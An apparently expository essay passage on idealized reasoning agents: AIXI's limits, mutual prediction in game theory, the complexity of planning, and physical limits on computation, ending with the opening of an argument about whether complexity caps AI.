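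Hutter also argued for AIXI on the grounds that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that the same is true of every agent, however foolish, because for any agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else.

It is hard to define a "natural" machine in a way that rules out contrived ones like the dogmatic machine. We might require that our machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. But the dogmatic machine in the example could meet this requirement, since it needs an interpreter of only 7 bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the interpreter in the other direction need not be long if the dogma is simple. We would also still have to choose the standard machine. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009),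 Hutter called the search for natural machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

A more promising repair is to make the agent explore more. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that pick one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. He proved that their performance approaches the best possible in the long run. Even if it were dogmatic, such an agent would eventually act on the hypothesis it gave a 1 per cent probability and try lever B. But exploring is safe only where mistakes are reversible, and an agent that tries everything may well make a fatal mistake.

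### An agent with no body

AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses. But a real machine runs on chips that can overheat, and an engineer can rewrite its program. AIXI could learn that its rewards stop after a hammer hits a certain metal box, but not that the box contains the computer it runs on.

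Faster hardware wouldn't help. AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments, and AIXI is uncomputable, so no world that contains AIXI is among them.

The obvious repair is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole record, including actions, so that the agent looks for programs that explain its own behaviour as well as its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI. They tested it on perhaps the simplest environment, in which the reward always equals the agent's action, 0 or 1. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge to this rule.

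Those sequences are uncomputable, and an opponent would have to choose them. Joint AIXI might never produce one, so the result doesn't show that the agent would fail in use. Wyeth and Hutter also found that rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any environment that involves no chance. They prefer a different repair, reflective AIXI, which uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to reason about agents as powerful as itself. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so they consider it unclear how it would treat the prospect of improving itself.

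### AIXI as the top of a scale

Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the top of an intelligence scale based on Legg and Hutter's score. They use the score informally and don't try to calculate it for real systems. Human-level AI falls somewhere along the scale, with superintelligence further up, and ever more powerful systems could approximate AIXI "from below". The researchers aim to reason about superintelligence from its theoretical maximum as well as by extrapolating from today's AI.

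They also suggest that today's language models may be approaching AIXI. Training a huge model to predict text from the internet resembles a limited form of Solomonoff's method, and adding search and planning would bring the model closer to AIXI. They call these arguments incomplete and acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a combustion engine.

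In theory, AIXI's Legg–Hutter score passes the approach-to-the-limit test for a harmless idealization. Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come as close as we like to AIXI's score, because an agent could store a table of what AIXI would do in the early rounds and act arbitrarily after that. Suppose each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before and the agent receives one bit per round. For the agent's score to differ from AIXI's by no more than 1 per cent of the full scale, the table would have to cover 459 rounds and contain about 10¹³⁸ entries. The universe has too few atoms to store that table, and nobody could compute its entries anyway.

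The theory does better with prediction, where the limit on wrong guesses explains why a learner with a good preference for simple hypotheses needs so little data. Real predictors also improve with more data and computing. However, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) points out that a real predictor can't rely on two defences of Solomonoff's method at once. One defence is that the choice of reference machine doesn't matter because the predictions converge as data accumulate. The other is that uncomputability doesn't matter because computable approximations exist, but these approximations don't always converge.

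The scale itself is less well founded, because each reference machine puts a different AIXI at the top and may rank the agents below it differently. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from the kinds of environment we care about. That should work well for a predictor, but an agent that refuses to try lever B would need to explore differently.

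AIXI acts on the world from outside it. More speed and memory bring a real computer no closer to that position, because it is still a physical object that can break. AIXI is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a learner could get from its data, but a poor guide to how a machine would repair, protect or rewrite itself, because its formula cannot represent a change in how AIXI chooses its actions.

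## Perfectly rational agents that must predict one another

Two perfect reasoners can make each other's forecasts impossible. The economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic example in 1928 and used it again in 1935. Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover to escape Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him. The train stops only once, at Canterbury. Moriarty sees Holmes leave and follows in a faster train. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee this and stop at Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on the train, which Moriarty can foresee too, and so on without end.

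Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) recounts how Morgenstern concluded that perfect foresight is self-contradictory. In his example, Moriarty is chasing Holmes by train. If each man foresaw the other's choice of station and acted on it, Moriarty would be at the same station as Holmes, and Holmes would be at a different one. Wolpert's theorem that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other rests on the same conflict.

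### Choosing at random

In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem by letting the players choose at random. They scored each outcome from Moriarty's side, and Holmes's scores are the negatives of these. Holmes does best if he reaches Dover alone, because he can then escape to the Continent.

| | Holmes gets off at Canterbury | Holmes goes on to Dover |
|---|---|---|
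| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | 100 | −50 |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 0 | 100 |

Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. He averages 100(1 − p) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury and 100p − 50(1 − p) if Holmes goes on. Holmes will pick whichever is lower, so Moriarty does best to make them equal. They are equal when p is 0.6, and Moriarty then averages 40 whatever Holmes does. By the same calculation, Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. They then end up at the same station 48 per cent of the time. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) points out that in Conan Doyle's story Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past towards Dover.

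Each man can now know the probabilities the other is using and still have no reason to change his own. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. But neither man can predict the other's choice with certainty. Moriarty's best guess about where Holmes will get off is right only 60 per cent of the time. The solution is also fragile, because Moriarty averages 40 at either station. He gains nothing by mixing them in the right proportions, except that Holmes could exploit any other mixture.

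### A program that can handle any opponent

An equilibrium is stable once the players reach it, but a theory of rational players should also explain how they reach it by reasoning. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore treated a player as a Turing machine that reads a description of its opponent and chooses a move. No such machine can choose the best reply to every opponent, as perfect rationality would require.

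Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each can keep left or right, and they pass safely if they make the same choice. Let R be the supposedly perfect program. We can write another program, D, that works out what R will do when it meets D and then does the opposite. R crashes whichever side it picks, although the other side would have been safe. Choosing by coin toss doesn't solve the problem, because D can calculate which side R is less likely to choose and keep to that side. R will then make the right choice at most half the time.

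D crashes on purpose, so we might ask R to cope only with sensible opponents. John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) describes such a result by David Canning. In many games, a program can choose the best reply to every opponent in some limited set and belong to that set itself. But the set has to include a rule for choosing between equilibria. For example, it might contain only drivers who keep left when either side would do, in which case the convention settles what the drivers were supposed to work out by reasoning.

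### Learning from past moves

Players who can't read each other's programs can still learn by watching each other over many rounds. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be using. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if both priors give some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

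Nachbar asked whether open-minded players would meet this condition. In his model, a player learns by updating the prior with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. A player optimizes by choosing the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the prior, counting later rounds for less. A player predicts well if its forecast for the rest of the game approaches the true probabilities. Against an opponent who chooses between two moves by tossing a coin, a good forecast gives each move a 50 per cent chance, since nobody could predict the next toss.

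His example uses matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they differ. Each thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails or toss a coin every time, and gives all three some probability. Each could learn to predict any of these strategies, but given these beliefs, none of them is as good as seeing what the other player does first and responding to that from then on.

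Suppose both do this and both start with heads. Anna expects more heads, so she keeps showing heads. Ben also expects more heads, so he switches to tails for good, and Anna loses every round after the first. She has seen a head and then a tail, which rules out both constant strategies, so she is certain that Ben is tossing a coin. Even a million tails in a row won't change her mind, because she has no other hypothesis left.

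Adding "watch first, then respond" to the list would not solve the problem, because the best reply to the longer list would be even more complicated. Nachbar proved this for any "neutral" list. Roughly, a neutral list treats the players and their moves alike, ignores the payoffs, and includes a non-random version of every random strategy. In many games, including matching pennies, no priors let both players learn to predict every strategy on such a list and also have a best reply on it. For any non-random strategy of Anna's on the list, Ben has one that beats it in every round, and neutrality puts Ben's strategy on the list too. If Anna could learn to predict Ben's strategy, she would not stick with one that always loses to it. Players who optimize therefore each choose a strategy that, in Nachbar's words, the opponent "was certain would not be played".

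Rational players can sometimes predict each other. Players who start in an equilibrium both optimize and predict, but Nachbar's theorem implies that players need more than an open mind to reach one. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to predict only optimal play, not everything on the list. He shows that they can learn to predict it in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games such as the one with the two drivers.

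### Playing for ice cream

Nachbar's players know each other's payoffs. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, dropped this assumption and proved a stronger result. Their players can start with any beliefs and learn by any rule that uses only past moves. A player optimizes if, at every point in the game, it chooses what its forecasts imply is best from then on. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its next-round forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows for occasional bad forecasts.

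Suppose Anna and Ben play matching pennies for snacks, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack. The table uses made-up prices to show what each outcome is worth to Ben.

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna shows heads | He buys an ice cream: −£1.00 | He gets a coke: +£1.10 |
| Anna shows tails | He gets crisps: +£0.90 | He buys a milk shake: −£1.05 |

Ben is indifferent between heads and tails only if he thinks Anna will show heads with probability exactly 13/27, or about 48.15 per cent. If he forecasts 48 per cent, heads is better by about half a penny, so a perfectly rational player must show heads for certain.

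After ten rounds, only finitely many sequences of moves could have occurred, so Ben could have reached only finitely many forecasts. His tastes could take any value within a range, so the probability that one of those forecasts leaves him exactly indifferent between the two sides is zero. The same is true of Anna, so both choose a definite side. But if both predicted well, each would know what the other was about to show, and whoever was about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be making a bad forecast.

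This short version assumes that the players care only about the current round. The full theorem also covers patient players, in two-player games where one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires randomizing over all the moves. If the players' tastes vary at random by small amounts, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. Foster and Young add that the forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. Someone who only counted heads and tails might not notice, because the totals can match the equilibrium even while the players mispredict each other.

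### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer called their condition a "grain of truth". The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies such that a player who assigns nonzero probability to all of them has a best reply within the set. Two such players could then assign nonzero probability to each other's strategies. AIXI doesn't meet this requirement because its hypotheses don't include any world that contains a second AIXI.

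Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the set cooperates until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. The best reply is always another strategy of this form, with a suitable t. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the set. They note that this is typical, because a learner usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers.

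### An oracle that may toss a coin

If Anna's program simulates Ben's and Ben's simulates Anna's, neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided this with an imaginary device that both programs can consult. A player gives the device a program and a number p, and asks whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than p. That program may itself consult the device. The device must answer "yes" if the true probability is above p and "no" if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the device may give either answer or choose one at random.

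A program can query the device about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the device always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the device answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, where either answer is allowed. Answering "yes" half the time is the only solution, just as only one published forecast of the underdog's vote came true.

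When a program never outputs anything, the device may divide the missing probability in any way that keeps its answers consistent. Because of this freedom, nobody can use it to solve the halting problem.

Leike and colleagues used the set of all strategies that a program with access to the device could follow. A player using a strategy from this set can estimate an opponent's probabilities without simulating the opponent. The player asks the device whether the chance of heads is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow the estimate to about one part in a thousand. The player can also calculate the value of each of its own moves this way.

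Ties are the remaining difficulty, as they were for AIXI. Suppose heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5. The player describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the device whether this probability is above one half. The answer is "yes", so the player shows heads. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly one half, and the player can act on whichever answer it gets. A program with the device can therefore carry out the best reply, so the best reply belongs to the set, and each player is among the other's hypotheses.

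Players who don't know the rules of the game can still get stuck with poor strategies. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which Anna repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Ben always shows heads. Either could win every round by responding to the other, but their dogmatic priors keep them from trying. Exploring agents of the kind Leike studied avoid this. In any computable game, the probability that each is playing almost the best reply approaches one over time.

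### How the impossibility results still hold

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why none of this contradicts the earlier theorems. Nachbar assumed that every random strategy has a non-random version, but some in the new set do not. Foster and Young let payoffs take any value in a continuous range, but here payoffs must be computable, so there are only countably many possible games. The device can also assign the missing probability so that two moves are exactly equal in value, which would almost never happen by chance. Perfectly rational players can therefore learn to predict each other, but only if the device arranges such ties.

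They also completed the 2016 proof, which had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Ordinary Bayesian learners who know the game and repeat it forever come close to an equilibrium without any extra exploration. In matching pennies, impatient players end up showing heads about half the time, although they are not instructed to randomize.

The device is limit computable. A program can fill in a table of answers to more and more questions, check the table for contradictions and go back when it finds one. Even so, Leike and colleagues described their solution as "purely theoretical".

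The assumption that all the players consult the same device is harder to accept. Suppose each of the two drivers asks a device which side the other is likely to keep to, then keeps to that side. A device could consistently predict "left" for both drivers or "right" for both, so drivers with different devices could crash even though each device was faultless by itself. Like Canning's limited set of programs, the shared device supplies a convention that the players haven't worked out for themselves. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify, but suggest that it might suit people who share a culture, or the parts of a single mind.

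### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by making the agent predict its own actions as well. It replaces AIXI's environments with whole universes that include the agent. What the agent learns about itself can then change what it expects of others. The preference for short programs encourages this, because a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

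This changes what counts as rational. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. Cooperating is worth 3s on average and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating has the higher average if s is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. If the other player is an exact copy of you, s is 1. A conventional game theorist would still recommend defecting, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's. The new agents follow evidential decision theory, in which the best action is the one you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right, and the mathematics doesn't settle the question.

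Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a kind of equilibrium in which each agent's strategy is nearly the best reply to its own beliefs, though those beliefs may be wrong about actions it never tries. The researchers see a resemblance to today's language models, which also use a single model to predict both their own outputs and what they receive from others. But the ideal agent depends on a reflective oracle and considers every computable universe, which no language model can do.

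## How the cost of planning grows, and how much computing physics allows

A planner that knows the rules of a small, finite world and has nobody to outguess can find the best plan without an oracle. The amount of computation it needs depends on how much of the world it can see and how compactly that world is described. Complexity theorists have measured this amount for several kinds of planning. They call a problem "hard" for a class if every problem in the class can be translated quickly into it, whether or not it belongs to the class itself. If it does belong, they call it "complete" for the class, and it is one of the hardest problems there.

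### Worlds in full view

In a one-player board game with a hundred squares, the player picks one of two dice on each turn, rolls it and moves, hoping to reach the last square within fifty turns. This is a Markov decision process, because the odds of each move depend only on the current square and the chosen die, and the player can always see the square. To play perfectly, we start with the last turn and find the better die for each square. We then use those results to do the same for the turn before, and so on back to the start. This method, called dynamic programming, takes only 5,000 small calculations, one for each square on each turn.

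Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving Markov decision processes is complete for P, which means that a fast method exists but probably can't be sped up drastically by splitting the work among many processors. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) add in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that the methods that are efficient in theory are not yet practical for large processes.

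Processes get large because states multiply. Each light switch in a house doubles the number of possible states, so a house with 50 switches has about 10¹⁵, although a few lines are enough to describe it. In classical planning, the planner works from a short description like this, can observe the whole state, and knows that each action has only one possible result. Bylander proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete in general (*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, 1994).

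Planning is difficult because of the time it takes rather than the memory it needs. Suppose 300 yes-or-no facts describe the world, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible situations. No plan needs more steps than that, because a longer one would repeat a situation. A program can check whether any plan leads from the start to the goal by trying every situation as a halfway point and testing each half in the same way, down to single actions. It has to store only one halfway point at a time for each of 300 levels of halving, which takes about 11 kilobytes, but it may have to try 2³⁰⁰ halfway points at every level.

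If the actions also involve chance, some planning problems can be proved hard without relying on a conjecture. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, by Martin Mundhenk and colleagues, reports that no polynomial-time method can find the best policy for some very compactly described processes.

### Why hidden facts make planning hard

Hidden facts can make planning hard even in a world with few states. Say there are 100 switches and 400 rules, each offering three alternatives, such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 8 is down, or switch 20 is up". Deciding whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule is an instance of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

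We can turn it into a planning problem. An examiner picks one of the 400 rules at random. The planner sets the switches one at a time, without learning which rule it is, and wins if the final setting obeys that rule. The examiner only has to track the rule, the next switch, and whether any switch so far has satisfied the rule. That makes about 400 × 100 × 2 = 80,000 states.

A planner that could see the rule would win easily by setting one of the three switches it mentions. Without seeing the rule, the planner can be certain of winning only if some setting obeys all 400 rules it might be facing, so a fast way to find the best plan would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with no observations at all is NP-complete.

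In another version, a coin toss sets every second switch, and the planner sees each result. To be certain of winning, the planner needs a good reply to every way the coins might fall, just as a player in the place-naming game needs a reply to every name an opponent might choose. This version is PSPACE-complete, and so is planning in partly observed processes generally when the number of steps is limited.

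The planner always knows what it believes, so it could treat its beliefs as the state. The problem then becomes a fully observed process again, but it has a state for every set of probabilities the planner might reach, and the number of these states can grow exponentially. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, even after unlimited preparation, a planner would most likely still need more than polynomial time or memory while acting.

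### Plans with no deadline

Some planning problems become undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Suppose a planner acts in a world with only seven states, cannot observe which state it is in, and succeeds if it stops in one particular state. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, proved that no program can always tell whether some sequence of actions succeeds with probability above 1/7. This holds even if the world's rules are fixed and only the starting probabilities vary.

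The proof uses a puzzle called the Post correspondence problem. There are a few kinds of card, with unlimited copies of each, and every card has one string of letters at the top and another at the bottom. The aim is to lay cards in a row so that the top and bottom read the same. If one card has A above AB and another has BA above A, laying them side by side gives ABA in both places. No program can always tell whether a set of cards has a solution, even when the set has only five kinds of card.

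In Rote's construction, each action lays one card. Seven states are too few to store a long string, so the construction stores it in the probabilities of being in those states, which can have any number of digits. If A is 11 and B is 12, then ABA becomes 0.111211. Moore's pinball machine uses the digits of the ball's position in the same way. The actions shift the probabilities so that the chance of success depends on the squared difference between the decimals for the top and bottom strings. That chance is above 1/7 if the strings match and below 1/7 if they don't.

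A planner that needs only a rough answer still can't avoid the problem if later rewards count in full, even though a long match beats 1/7 by only a tiny margin. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), by Madani, Hanks and Condon, shows that even approximate answers are undecidable in that case. Their earlier, shorter paper, *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), had already extended older results about blind machines to planners that make observations.

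If later rewards count for less, the exact question is still undecidable, but a planner can compute an approximate answer. For example, if each reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight, so the planner can ignore the rest and solve a problem with a 44-step deadline. Undecidability is therefore a serious obstacle only for a planner that gives distant rewards as much weight as near ones.

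### Teams that can't compare notes

Robots on a football team share an objective, but each sees a different part of the pitch. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete, even with two players and a deadline. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, so a solution to one of its problems may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

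Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a square floor of a given size can be tiled with certain types of tile, given a list of which types may lie side by side. Suppose the floor is about a million squares wide. Two players each hear the coordinates of one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it without knowing what the other heard. If they have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if they have neighbouring squares, their tiles must fit. They can be certain of success only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole floor. The coordinates of a square take 40 bits, but the players' plan has to cover about a trillion squares.

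*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the players' lack of shared beliefs, and notes that a channel that made every observation public would turn the team back into a single planner. Messages help less when sending them carries a penalty, because the team then has to plan when to send them. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication didn't lower the worst-case complexity of the problems they studied. But some of those problems were much easier to begin with. For instance, if each robot's movements and observations are independent of the others', the complexity can be lower, in some cases as low as P.

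Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, where the players may have different goals, is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. A correlated equilibrium is easier to find, taking only polynomial time. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted signal, such as a traffic light, advises each player what to do, and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

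### Working out the odds

A planner that can't see everything also has to work out what its evidence implies. Bayesian networks represent this task as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table giving the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. In *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Huggins (2013) explains Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that calculating exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard.

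Calculating a probability can be as hard as solving satisfiability. Suppose 100 coin tosses set the switches, and a lamp lights only if the result obeys all 400 rules. The chance that the lamp lights is above zero if a valid setting exists and zero otherwise, so anyone who could calculate that chance could solve satisfiability. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would also be enough, because it would be zero only when the true chance was zero.

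Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability to within a fixed margin is also NP-hard when the network includes evidence. According to the textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, this is true of any margin below 0.5. An answer of "one half" is never off by more than 0.5, so it is hard to guarantee more accuracy than that fixed guess provides.

Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomized method for networks without extreme probabilities, where causes make their effects only somewhat more or less likely. The lamp is extreme because one switch can change its chance of lighting from zero to certainty. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of near-certainty, which is encouraging for a reasoner in a noisy world.

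### Counting plans

Suppose a doctor decides each day whether to give a patient a drug, and the next morning finds the patient better or worse. A plan has to state what to do on the first day, then what to do after each possible morning report, and so on. It contains one decision for the first day, two for the second and four for the third. Over h days, that makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(h−1) = 2^h − 1 decisions

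Each decision has two options, so there are 2^(2^h − 1) possible plans.

| Days | Decisions in a plan | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 6 | 63 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8 | 255 | 6 × 10⁷⁶ |
| 9 | 511 | 7 × 10¹⁵³ |

Planning one more day ahead roughly squares the number of possible plans. A planner that compared them all would soon run out of computing power, and we can use physics to estimate how soon.

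### What physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a computer erased only one bit for each of the eight-day plans, it would use as much energy as a trillion stars like the Sun give out in their lifetimes. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing. Lloyd points out in *Computational capacity of the universe* that flipping a bit requires energy but need not turn it into heat, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid releasing this heat.

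Hans-Joachim Bremermann's limit applies to computing speed. He combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum mechanics and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h bits a second, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, where h is Planck's constant. A computer with the mass of the Earth could process about 8 × 10⁷⁴ bits a second. If it checked one plan for each bit it processed, it would finish the eight-day plans in just over a minute, but the nine-day plans would take about 10⁷¹ years.

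Lloyd calculated the limit for the whole universe. He used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which says that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second (ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π). *The Observer World* (2026) puts the energy of the observable universe at about 10⁶⁹ joules and its age at 4.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. With these figures, the theorem allows

6 × 10¹⁰² operations a second × 4.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10¹²⁰ operations

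Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe, working as one computer since the Big Bang, could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. That would be enough to check every eight-day plan, but only about one in 10³⁴ of the nine-day plans.

Waiting would not change this limit much. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculate that the expansion of the universe is carrying matter out of reach fast enough to limit any civilization's total future computing to a finite amount comparable to Lloyd's figure.

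Lloyd's estimates of 10¹²⁰ operations and 10⁹⁰ bits are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. Laplace's demon could not run that simulation on a computer built from only part of the universe, even if it had all the data.

Real computers are nowhere near these limits. In mid-2026 the research group Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. Each arithmetic operation involves many of Lloyd's elementary ones, but this makes little difference to a gap of a factor of about 10⁹³. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach Lloyd's total in about 133 years, so the growth has to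 slow down long before then. Engineers will run short of money, chips and electricity before they reach the physical limit.

### Why the count proves little

A laptop can find the best nine-day plan in under a second because it doesn't need to compare whole plans. The best choice if the patient gets better doesn't depend on what the doctor would do if the patient got worse, so a program can solve each case separately.

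The perfect reasoner starts with the last day. For every possible record of past treatments and morning reports, it works out how likely the patient is to recover with and without the drug, and keeps the better option. Then it does the same for the day before, and so on back to the first day. Each day adds one of four entries to the record (drug or no drug, better or worse), so an eight-day plan requires 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁷ = 21,845 comparisons, and a nine-day plan requires 87,381.

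The table shows how many days ahead a planner could look with different amounts of computing, if checking a plan or comparing two options took one operation.

| Computing available | Operations | Days ahead, checking every plan | Days ahead, working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run today | 10²⁷ | 6 | 45 |
| An Earth-mass computer at Bremermann's limit for a year | 3 × 10⁸² | 8 | 137 |
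| The universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 8 | 200 |

The better method adds far more days to the plan than the bigger computer does. But the computing it needs still grows exponentially with the number of days, so if available computing grows fivefold each year, the plan can lengthen by only a little over one day a year. The method can do better if many records leave the doctor with the same beliefs, because the program can then treat those records as one case.

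The method doesn't work for a team. If two doctors each see half of a patient's symptoms, the best choice for one depends on what the other would do in every case that looks the same to the first, so a program can't settle the cases one at a time.

The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel makes the same point by comparing chess with nim, a simple game that can have more possible moves than chess but has an easy winning strategy. The number of moves therefore doesn't explain why chess is hard, though people often say it does. In nim, players take turns to remove any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can win by writing the pile sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the right move is to take two counters from the pile of 3.

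### Which results depend on a conjecture

Proving that a problem is hard requires ruling out clever methods as well as naive ones. Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein did this for chess on large boards in *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*.

The proof that perfect play in chess on ever larger boards takes exponential time uses a version of Turing's argument about the halting problem. Given exponential time, a program can run any polynomial-time program on that program's own text and output the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can do this task, because on its own text it would have to contradict itself. Chess on ever larger boards is EXPTIME-complete, so a polynomial-time method for chess could be used to do this task in polynomial time too.

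Nobody has found a similar proof for PSPACE. Theorists have not been able to show that a program with polynomial memory and plenty of time can solve any problem that a polynomial-time program can't. The table separates the results that depend on an unproven assumption of this kind from those that don't. All the results concern worst-case hardness.

| Problem | Complexity | Is there a fast general method? |
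|---|---|---|
| Fully observed process with every state listed | P-complete | Yes |
| Planning with no observations, with a deadline | NP-complete | Not if P and NP differ |
| Exact or approximate Bayesian inference | NP-hard | Not if P and NP differ |
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | Not if P and PSPACE differ |
| Partly observed process with a deadline | PSPACE-complete | Not if P and PSPACE differ |
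| Chess on ever larger boards | EXPTIME-complete | No |
| Team with separate observations and a deadline | NEXP-complete | No |
| Partly observed process with no deadline | Undecidable | No, and no slow one either |

For inference by randomized methods, the assumption has to be slightly stronger, that such methods can't solve NP-complete problems quickly.

It is safer to assume that P differs from PSPACE than that it differs from NP, because PSPACE contains NP. If P equaled NP, the blind planner with its 100 switches would have a fast method, but classical planning might still be slow, and large-board chess and team planning certainly would be.

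## From hard problems to weak machines: an argument and its gaps

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that AI can't get far ahead of people. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument in order to reject it. It has five main premises:

1. Most tasks that require intelligence are NP-hard or harder.
2. Nobody can solve tasks that hard unless they are small.
3. The best reasoner can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than anybody else.
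4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five are true, an AI could become the best reasoner in the world without changing the world much.

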